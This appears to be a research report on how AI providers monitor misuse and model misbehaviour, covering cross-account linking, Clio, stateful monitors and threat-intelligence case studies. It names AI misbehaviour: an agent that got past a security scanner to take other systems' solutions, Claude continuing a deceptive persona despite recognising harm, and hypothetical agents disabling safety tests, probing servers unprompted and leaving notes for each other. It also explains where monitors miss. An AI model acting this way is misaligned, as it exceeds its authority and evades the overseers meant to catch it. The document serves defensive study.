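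A setting meant to mark internal use caused the gap. The gap had existed since Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so there was no normal number of flags from these platforms against which anyone could have noticed a sudden drop.

After Anthropic found the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the humans had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served good or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

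The review was manageable because Anthropic could set aside 95% of the flags based on where the transcripts came from. It also looked only for misuse by people. Sonnet 5 checked what they had written for one subject, so it would not have flagged a model that had misled a contractor or ignored an instruction.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also thinks that finding the gap points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised the risk level it gave in that report from very low to low.

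An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had used a flaw to get an API key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers that block answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but The Next Web mentions no automatic alert before the tip.

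Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic runs classifiers on its released models, but gives some outside testers unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards so that they can measure what the models can do. The company has also had the least time to discover faults in its unreleased models.

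## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

Cross-account monitoring combines evidence from several sessions or accounts before judging it. Providers and researchers developed it to catch people who spread misuse over many accounts. It also looks like the natural way to find the four hundred agents that each disable a safety test, because a provider that saw all the cases together would be unlikely to attribute them to chance.

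### Harm that no single session shows

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a company that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on the apps was human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. The company's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in any single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

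Attackers also deliberately split up harmful work. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had broken their operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work, and Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

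To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues built a system that divides a computer-security exercise among several agents, none of which knows the overall goal. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught essentially every attack that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of attacks spread across several. The monitor read each transcript separately, and each one looked like ordinary engineering.

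### Linking by owner and linking by content

Identity links connect accounts that seem to have the same operator, because they share a payment card, a network address or a device, or because their pattern of activity suggests it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced the accounts to particular researchers at the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request.

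Timing can link accounts even when the payment details differ. In Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, the example is eight programs that share forty API keys. At most eight keys are busy at once, and when one goes quiet another soon starts, so the total number of requests in progress hardly changes. Khilar, an independent researcher, captures this with a ratio:

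R = (variance of the total number of requests in progress) / (sum of the variances for each key)

R is about 1 for unrelated users, because their busy periods are independent. It falls below 1 for keys that take turns, because rises in one key's usage offset falls in another's.

Timing tests that started with a fifth of a campaign's keys could pick out the rest within 20 minutes for several common ways of sharing work among keys. The tests ranked a key from the campaign above an unrelated key at least 92% of the time. But a company that spreads its own work over ten keys produces the same pattern, and Khilar concludes that timing shows "that accounts share machinery, not why".

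Providers can link sessions by their content. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but variations of it sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting the answers to train another model.

This kind of link still works when the accounts hide their owner, but ordinary people also send similar requests. Hundreds of students can ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, for example. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, argues that a monitor can pick out a campaign only when the campaign looks at least as unusual as every harmless group active that week.

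Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks. Then no test can detect the campaign in more than a fraction α/π of the weeks when it is active. For example, if such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no test can detect the campaign more than 5% of the time.

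Khilar tested this on real chatbot conversations by adding 50 accounts that together sent questions from a public dataset. The monitor caught these campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, while monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost none. But these accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each experiment. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. Harmless groups running a standard maths benchmark from a few accounts also set off one of the tests in about 80% of weeks.

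### Clio and hierarchical summarisation

Anthropic has published two methods for linking sessions by content. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that shows analysts what people use Claude for without making them read the conversations. A model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving private details out of the answers, which are called facets.

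Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a set of points, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A language model then reads samples from each cluster, gives the cluster a title and a summary, and arranges the clusters under broader headings.

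Analysts see these titled clusters on a map, which they can colour by size, growth rate or safety score. They can zoom in from a heading like "Writing" to a suspiciously large cluster of formulaic text for search engines. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

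In general research, Clio discards clusters that contain only a few accounts, to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum cluster size. In safety investigations, Anthropic drops this rule and lets a small number of authorised staff trace a cluster back to its accounts.

One of these investigations began with a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another cluster came from accounts that all used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play.

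Clio can also find problems that nobody has described in advance. When Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of computer-use sessions to look for unexpected harms. Anthropic also compared Clio's results with its classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster, and found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A tool like Clio could supply the first examples for a classifier to detect misbehaving agents.

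Clio's limits matter more for agents, though. Tamkin and colleagues write that it is not useful for rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious. Safety investigations cover only part of the traffic from Anthropic's own API and exclude certain customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic takes no automatic action on the clusters, so nothing happens until a person looks at the map and notices an odd cluster.

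Hierarchical summarisation gives a closer view of each user's activity. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) presented it as a way to monitor agents that operate computers. An agent that clicks a button on a web page may be testing the page or defrauding an advertiser, and the difference only becomes clear over many clicks.

A model first summarises each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language. The model then reads hundreds of summaries together and writes a report on the overall pattern of use. The report rates possible harm and cites the exchanges behind its conclusions. Staff can check these exchanges along with a random sample of others.

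Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether an exchange was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered. But *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), by outside researchers, tried monitors that read the agents' actions and reasoning, as well as hierarchical summaries, and found computer-using agents substantially harder to monitor than chatbots.

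Anthropic usually writes one report per user. That suits a click farm, where one customer's agent does the same thing thousands of times. But the four hundred disabled safety tests would be spread across four hundred reports, each of which would mention at most one.

### Stateful monitoring, step by step

Clio sorts past conversations, so it can't stop an attack in progress. Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that does similar work as each request arrives. They call it stateful because it keeps evidence from other sessions.

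When a request comes in, a standard monitor reads it with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, *e*. The system has already grouped earlier requests into clusters, and for each cluster *j* it keeps a centroid, *c*ⱼ, which is roughly the average of the embeddings in it. It then finds the cluster with the closest match:

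j* = arg max ⟨e, cⱼ⟩

The brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A higher value means the texts are more alike. If the highest value is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster *j** and shifts that cluster's centroid slightly. For example, if the threshold is 0.8, a request that scores 0.86 against one cluster and 0.41 against another joins the first. Comparing requests with clusters takes far less time than comparing them with every earlier transcript.

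Each cluster has a buffer that stores its suspicious transcripts in order of score and drops duplicates. The system calls a cross-context judge, a language model that reads transcripts from several sessions together, if the new request looks very suspicious by itself or if the cluster has built up enough evidence. A cluster has enough evidence when the *k* highest scores in its buffer add up to more than a threshold and *k* earlier transcripts are above a minimum score. If *k* were 3 and the threshold 1.5, three sessions scoring 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would be enough to call the judge, even though none would be alarming alone.

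The judge receives a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious transcripts, each labelled with its session. It is instructed to give much more weight to offensive steps that recur in different sessions than to repetition within one. It then allows or refuses the latest request. About 99% of traffic passes through with almost no extra delay, because the system rarely calls the judge.

Brown and colleagues compared this design with a standard monitor that ran on the same language model but saw one conversation at a time.

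| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, stricter settings | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, stricter settings | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor was better in every comparison, but its error rates are far too high for a large provider. At a rate of 1.47%, it would wrongly refuse something in 147,000 of 10 million harmless conversations. The measure of success is also generous, since a campaign counts as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests.

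Brown and colleagues simulated the traffic by inserting their own attacks into public recordings of coding agents and web chats. Even in the harder test, about 1% of conversations belonged to an attack. Real misuse is probably much rarer, so a larger share of flags would be wrong. The researchers also report that the advantage over standard monitoring shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic grows very large.

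Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system. They found that related activity could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous transcripts caused false alarms by staying in memory too long. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems.

In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its rules, because people tried variations of the same approach from one account after another. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag harmful requests. This is encouraging for detecting correlated behaviour, provided the repeated action looks suspicious enough for the monitor to keep a record of it.

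### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The best public evidence that a provider can find coordinated accounts at scale comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic calls it illicit when a competitor secretly harvests Claude's answers, typically through fake accounts and stolen credentials.

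In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese labs. Its September report describes further campaigns by seven labs. The table shows four of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
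| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These figures come from Anthropic, and *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, presents them as allegations. The counts can also change a great deal. *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026), in The News International, gave Anthropic's earlier total for Alibaba as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April and June. The periods differ, so the campaign may have grown, but such totals also depend on how many accounts investigators have connected.

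Anthropic used both kinds of link. It looks for irregular activity in metadata to identify accounts that belong to proxy services, which resell access to Claude through networks of fake customers. It also uses specialised classifiers to find signs of extraction in the text. Alibaba's system, for example, added the same instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against such networks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also make users prove their identity when an account appears to be reselling access or operating from an unsupported country. According to provider figures quoted by Khilar, classifiers ban tens of thousands of distillation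 accounts, often within two hours of their joining a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

Linking accounts matters most when the requests themselves are genuine. Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. Real people had written those requests for their own purposes, and Khilar argues that a monitor that reads only the queries may be unable to tell such traffic from ordinary use. The accounts that sent it still belonged to one network, so Anthropic could also look for links between them.

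These campaigns were also very large. At Alibaba's peak, each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, all to collect training material for one company. By contrast, an agent that switches off one safety test adds a single command to a customer's ordinary work.

### Agents that share only a model

The four hundred companies in the safety-test example are unrelated. They pay with their own cards and connect from their own offices, so a search for shared ownership would find no link between them. Khilar's timing tests would find nothing either, since the agents don't take turns on a shared set of keys. Identity links help only when the misbehaving agents belong to one customer, who might also notice the misbehaviour.

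Grouping sessions by content is more promising, but the result depends on which content the provider compares. Clio usually groups sessions by the task the user wanted done. One of the four hundred agents may be fixing payroll software and another a video game, so their sessions would fall into different clusters. It would be more useful to group sessions by which checks the agent disabled and whether the user had asked for that. Clio can group sessions by other criteria, but someone at the provider would have to think of using these.

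The stateful monitor can miss a large cluster of misbehaviour if each act in it gets a low suspicion score. Suppose the standard monitor gives each disabled test a score of 0.05. With *k* set to 3 and a threshold of 1.5, as in the earlier example, the stateful monitor adds up only the three highest scores, so four hundred disabled tests total 0.15, the same as three. The cluster would never reach the threshold, however many agents joined it. Adding up all the scores wouldn't solve this, because any large cluster of harmless requests would then set off the alarm.

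Even if the cluster did reach the judge, the judge might allow the requests, because its instructions concern attackers who divide up a cyberattack. It is instructed to allow a request when the evidence does not form a coherent offensive pattern, and four hundred agents that independently take the same improper shortcut are not carrying out parts of one attack.

A provider could avoid some of these problems by linking sessions before deciding whether they look harmful. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) treats linking and judging as separate tasks, and its linking method did much better on a controlled benchmark than detectors that relied on suspicion scores. But the campaigns in that benchmark came from a single adversary who planted related instructions with many agents, and there may be no such instructions to compare if the misbehaviour comes from the model itself.

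Harmless activity can also look like coordinated misbehaviour. For example, developers tell agents to disable tests every day, for good reasons. By Khilar's formula, if a harmless group that looks identical appears every week, π is 1, and a provider that accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks can detect the fault in at most 1% of weeks. To do better, the monitor has to use something that differs between the two groups, such as whether the user asked for the test to be disabled. Agents on the same model also tend to write and work alike when nothing is wrong, so the provider may need to compare the fleet's behaviour with its past behaviour to notice a change.

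The cases are also rare. Four hundred sessions among 10 million are 0.004% of the traffic, and Khilar's detectors failed even when a campaign made up 2.5% of accounts.

Cross-account monitoring is more likely to work when the agents do something blatant. If thirty agents at different companies tried to break into the same system, the standard monitor would probably score many of their actions highly, and similar actions would fall into the same clusters. The cross-context judge could then connect them without knowing who owned the accounts. It would probably attribute the actions to one attacker with thirty accounts, but it could still refuse the requests.

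Agents that coordinate may also visit the same website. If they leave notes for each other on an obscure web page, its address will appear in the tool calls of agents working for otherwise unrelated customers. Anthropic already publishes web domains and network addresses from its misuse investigations so that others can look for them, and a provider could search its own transcripts in the same way. This works poorly for popular sites, which many agents visit for ordinary reasons, and it can't reveal correlated behaviour that doesn't involve a shared site.

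Linking works best once somebody has found the first cases. When Khilar gave the content-based monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it ended up with 96% to 100% of them, although the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds. Similarly, if a customer complained that an agent had disabled a safety test and hidden the change, the provider could search its remaining transcripts for the same action and find out how many other customers were affected, but this would depend on the customer noticing first.

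## Threat-intelligence teams and what their reports show

A provider's threat-intelligence team often has to find the first case of a new kind of misbehaviour before the provider can search its records for similar ones. Investigators can read a whole transcript, compare it with news reports and ask another company what it has seen, so they are more likely than a classifier to recognise something nobody had described in advance. Their published case reports give the public its most detailed view of what provider monitoring catches.

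### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. In the first four, investigators go from a suspicion to banning the accounts. In the last two, they use what they learned to improve classifiers, policies and products, and share it with governments, partners and the public.

One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report shows most of these steps. In May 2026 a classifier stopped Claude from answering a request to help write a grant application for research that might have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators then looked further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

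They traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid the text of its requests. But its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, where they referred to the scientists as customers who disliked being blocked. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform the same month, but the operator returned within days.

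OpenAI describes its cases in a similar way. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) have separate headings for the actor, the actor's behaviour, the text the models produced and the impact. Each one starts by describing the people involved.

The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a series from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, drew on the use of Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google company that helps organisations after a break-in. Google can therefore start an investigation from a victim's computers as well as from its own records, and it also covers attacks that used other companies' models. When the misuse involves Gemini, Google disables the accounts. It also relies on classifiers and protections built into the model.

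### Where the first lead comes from

Anthropic's investigators get leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The September report has nine case studies of influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Two of these cases began with internal detections, five with internal investigations and two with outside tips. The label "internal investigations" leaves unclear what prompted the investigators to look. The report's case studies of hacking omit what first alerted the company.

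All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, supplied one of the tips. The project had shown that Wagner created and funded a radio station in the Central African Republic. The tip led Anthropic to an account that produced the station's daily pro-Russian content. In the transcripts, most of this looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist.

The other tip came from OpenAI, which had seen a banned actor return to its platform and shared the lead as the last step of its procedure. Anthropic investigated and found a Kenyan account that ordered tweets in batches of 50 and told Claude to make them look spontaneous.

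Anthropic's own systems had probably missed the activity behind both tips. The radio operation ran every day, and Anthropic first identified it because outsiders had studied the station. Anthropic's systems might have found the account later, but they hadn't by then.

### What the reports disclose about five cases

Anthropic labels each group it investigates GTG, for "generative threat group", followed by a number. GTG-1002 ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic identified by combining evidence from separate sessions and disclosed in November 2025. The group gave Claude Code hacking tools, let it carry out much of the attack by itself, and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. A later analysis by Guru and colleagues covers the group's methods but not how the investigation started.

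GTG-20006 is the Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Investigators counted more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole over 300,000 national identity records from one North African agency. Anthropic explains in detail why it believes the group is Russian, citing an operator's language and nickname, the choice of targets, and a match with public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the group or how long the group had been using Claude.

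Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used a stolen API key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity platform. Anthropic does not say who noticed the theft. If its own monitoring did, it took about three weeks. But the key's owner may have noticed a strange bill, in which case the monitoring may have missed the theft altogether.

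OpenAI's February report includes Operation "Date Bait", a romance scam run from Cambodia that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scammers had pasted in their messages to victims and asked for daily reports on how much money each victim might still pay. One asked for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". These details reveal the scam, but OpenAI doesn't say what first alerted it or how long the operation ran.

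The table sets these four cases beside the grant application, whose first signal Anthropic does give.

| Case | First signal | Time before disruption | Accounts | What identified the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Not given by Guru and colleagues | Not given by Guru and colleagues | Not given by Guru and colleagues | Related evidence in separate sessions |
| GTG-20006 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Language, nickname, targets, match with public reporting |
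| Stolen API key | Not stated | Key in use for about three weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Date Bait" | Not stated | Not stated | A cluster, plus one API customer | The scammers' own descriptions of their work |
| Virus grant application | Classifier block | Bans in the same month as the block | Number not stated | Civilian applicants at a military institute |

Other cases in the September report involved multiple accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Two Iranian surveillance units had 16 accounts between them. A small Russian team building software for attack drones had nine accounts. It began the project in mid-May 2026, so Anthropic stopped it within about three and a half months.

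It is hard to judge how quickly a provider acted, even when dates are available. Anthropic writes that it disrupted a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites "early", before it had built a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles. Its sites posted almost identical stories within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, and the report covers only disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least eleven weeks after those posts.

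### Reports published since September

Google published its latest tracker on 16 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, it describes exploit_agent, a framework that finds and exploits software flaws with no human involved. Google linked the framework to activity against French websites, particularly in media, entertainment and education. *Google威脅情報報告*, in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, reports that the framework used Russian-language tools and that Google considers this the first case in which nobody took part in producing the attack.

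The coverage focuses on what the framework did. The first trace of such a case could appear in a model's records, on a victim's server or on a criminal forum, and Google's investigators work with all three. An AI company that sees only its own traffic would have to rely on its model's records, and would have no evidence if the attackers used someone else's model.

On 8 October, OpenAI published a report about two operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. It did not disclose how many accounts the operations had used. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russian operation set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. OpenAI's investigators had to distinguish the people who did the work from those who directed it.

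The case also shows the danger of trusting what operators write. The Russians asked OpenAI's models to help find incidents they could take credit for, whether or not they had played a part in them. But investigators often have little other evidence of an operation's effects. For example, OpenAI's estimate of the damage from "Date Bait" rests mainly on what the scammers typed, and OpenAI couldn't verify it.

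### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic looked for patterns across 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had found some of these accounts, and investigators had found others. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the actions in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

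They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, how much the model had contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

Most of the people behind the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. On 560 accounts they worked on malware, while on only 54 they used the model to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

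The signs that investigators traditionally rely on correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score, at 0.28 for the actor's technical skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques used. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. It stood out because its agents chained the techniques into one operation with little human help. ATT&CK has no entries for that kind of autonomy, so counting techniques would not have revealed what made the group dangerous.

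A detector that looks for an unusual number of techniques could therefore miss a dangerous agent, whoever started it. Anthropic's planned signals for long autonomous operations might catch one, but they cover how an agent operates, not whether anyone asked it to act.

The study's main limitation is its selection of accounts. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger set of banned ones because they had enough detail about them. This could have inflated the share that used Claude Code (80%), since a coding agent leaves a fuller record than a short chat. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may also account for part of the rise in risk. Because they studied only banned accounts, they couldn't compare attackers who were caught with those who weren't.

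### Catches without a miss rate

The published cases show that provider monitoring can uncover large, careful operations, including some run by governments. Readers can't tell from these cases how often it does, because a team that caught 1% of operations could publish reports as impressive as those of a team that caught 90%.

The published cases are also a tiny, hand-picked part of enforcement. Anthropic states that those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. By comparison, OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week over attempts to copy its models.

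Careless people are probably overrepresented in these reports too. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation. Anthropic's biology team similarly says that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, while skilled ones ask questions that look beneficial. An operation whose members never mentioned what they were doing would be harder to find and write up.

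Even the absence of cases is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and points to their safeguards as the reason. That may be right, but Anthropic would also have found none if its monitoring had missed the hacking.

Providers could estimate what they miss by comparing two independent searches, as ecologists do when they count fish. Suppose a provider's own systems find 60 operations in a year, and outside researchers report 20, of which the provider already knew about 12. Its systems then caught 60% of the operations that outsiders found. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is

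N = (60 × 20) / 12 = 100

The two searches together found 68 different operations, so about 32 would remain undetected. The real number could be higher, because both searches tend to miss quiet operations. To make this estimate, a provider would have to count the tips about operations it already knew of. Anthropic's September report describes two tips that led to new cases but doesn't give that count.

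A more direct method is to choose a group of accounts and read what they did. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search found harmless cases as well as worrying ones because it started from a group of users rather than an alert. A similar search of a random sample of all agent sessions would give some idea of how often agents exceed their instructions.

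### When nobody is behind the account

Suppose the insurance company's coding agent, while looking for the missing nightly report, starts probing another company's servers. A classifier flags the commands and an investigator opens a case. The records show months of ordinary work by the insurer, followed by an attack. The investigator has to work out who did it, and past cases suggest that either the customer is malicious or someone has stolen the customer's key.

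An investigator who knows of past key thefts has good reason to suspect another when a respectable customer's account launches an attack. Anthropic lists "cover" among the advantages of a stolen key because investigators may attribute the thief's activity to the key's legitimate owner. A lone activist who attacked European political parties ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and his traffic was mixed in with the owners' own.

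In the insurer's case, the investigator would probably advise the insurer to cancel the key. The insurer would issue a new one, and the same agent would go back to work. If the agent started probing servers again, it would look as if the thief had returned.

The lack of a human at the keyboard wouldn't show that agents were acting on their own. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers whose thirteen collection agents ran on a schedule and whose research into software flaws continued while its members were away. Investigators have therefore already seen agents carry out attacks for long periods with nobody watching, and in those cases a person had set them up.

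A long history of harmless work doesn't prove that a customer is innocent. Eight of the Russian drone team's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work. A customer's denial is also weak evidence, since guilty customers can deny everything too.

Similar behaviour on several accounts could mislead investigators further. Anthropic attributes one influence operation to an Iranian opposition group, although the people involved didn't share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate. The company's investigators found the same playbook in every workspace and learned that at least four of the people worked for the group's media outlets. A common organiser is a reasonable guess when people follow the same playbook, but agents that share a model may do so without one. The more alike the agents behaved, the more they would look like one hidden actor.

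Even a careful investigator could make this mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in which a customer's agent attacks someone. A person is responsible in 990 of them, and the model acted unprompted in the other ten. An investigator who always blames a person is right 99% of the time and has little reason to doubt the method. Someone would notice the ten errors only by putting those cases together and seeing that they had no culprit in common.

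Anthropic's September report describes no case in which the company first blamed a customer for something its model had done alone, so this danger is an inference from how the procedure works. If such a mistake went uncorrected, it would appear in the public record as misuse. Guru and colleagues treat all 832 accounts in their dataset as threat actors, so an innocent customer with a misbehaving agent would either be missing from it or be counted as an attacker.

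### Tips and close reading

Investigators can still catch a misbehaving model, because much of their work doesn't depend on who caused the harm. A company can report an attack on its servers without knowing whether a person ordered it. If the company calls in Mandiant, the investigation starts from the damaged machines and works backwards. Researchers who find agents leaving odd messages on a public website can tell the provider, as All Eyes on Wagner told Anthropic about the radio station.

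Once investigators have a lead, a transcript can show where the behaviour began. A thief using the insurer's key would start his own session with his own instructions. If the agent acted unprompted, the probing would follow an engineer's question about a nightly report, with no request for an attack in between. The investigator would also have to check every file and web page the agent had read, in case one contained a planted instruction. This is possible only if the provider kept the whole session.

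Investigators already read closely enough to notice what the model did. In the dating-app case, they found a few exchanges in which Claude's reasoning recognised the harm but Claude carried on in character, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness. In a Chinese surveillance case, they recorded that Claude correctly refused a request, then gave in when the user tried again. Anthropic is using the findings from that case to train its models and develop new safeguards.

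They recorded these as failures to refuse a person, as one would expect from a team that investigates misuse. But the same reading could reveal an agent that did something nobody had requested. When Anthropic's investigators assess a hacking case, they also try to measure uplift, or how much more harm the actor did with AI than without it, which requires separating the model's contribution from the person's. If they found that the person had contributed nothing, they would have a strong reason to examine the model.

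Investigators can also learn a lot about a wider operation from one account. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports. These suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and was part of an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's investigators then found matching activity online. A single well-documented agent session might lead investigators to a website or shared file that other agents were using.

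Both methods work best for conspicuous harm, such as a break-in, where the victim wants to know what happened. When an agent switches off a safety test, the people affected are the provider's own customers, and Anthropic doesn't list customer complaints among its sources of leads. A company that finds the test disabled is more likely to turn it back on and tighten its own settings than to contact a team that investigates espionage and fraud. Even if one of the four hundred companies did contact the team, the investigator would see a single customer with a misbehaving coding agent, and would look for the other 399 only if they suspected the model.

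## Monitors that look for misbehaviour by the model itself

OpenAI and Anthropic also run monitors that look for misbehaviour by the model rather than by the customer. So far these mostly cover agents used inside the two companies. Such a monitor would compare what the insurer's agent did with what the engineer asked for, and probing another company's servers is unrelated to the engineer's request to deal with a missing nightly report. The monitor could flag the agent without anyone first determining whether the engineer was a criminal.

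### What the agent was allowed to do

A monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself compares the agent's actions with what the user and the company that set up the agent authorised, whereas an abuse classifier compares an exchange with a list of forbidden uses. The monitor therefore needs the instructions as well as the tool calls and their results.

It isn't always clear whether an agent's action was authorised. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, covers actions that go against the company's written principles for Claude or are otherwise plainly undesirable, even if the model didn't intend the harm. It excludes deliberate misuse by users and, unlike Anthropic's February assessment, "honest mistakes" by the model. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have ignored the limits of its permission or misunderstood them, and its commands look the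 same either way.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model checks an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve itself. When a security scanner blocked it, the agent found a way past. Each step could have looked acceptable alone, but the agent stated their purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

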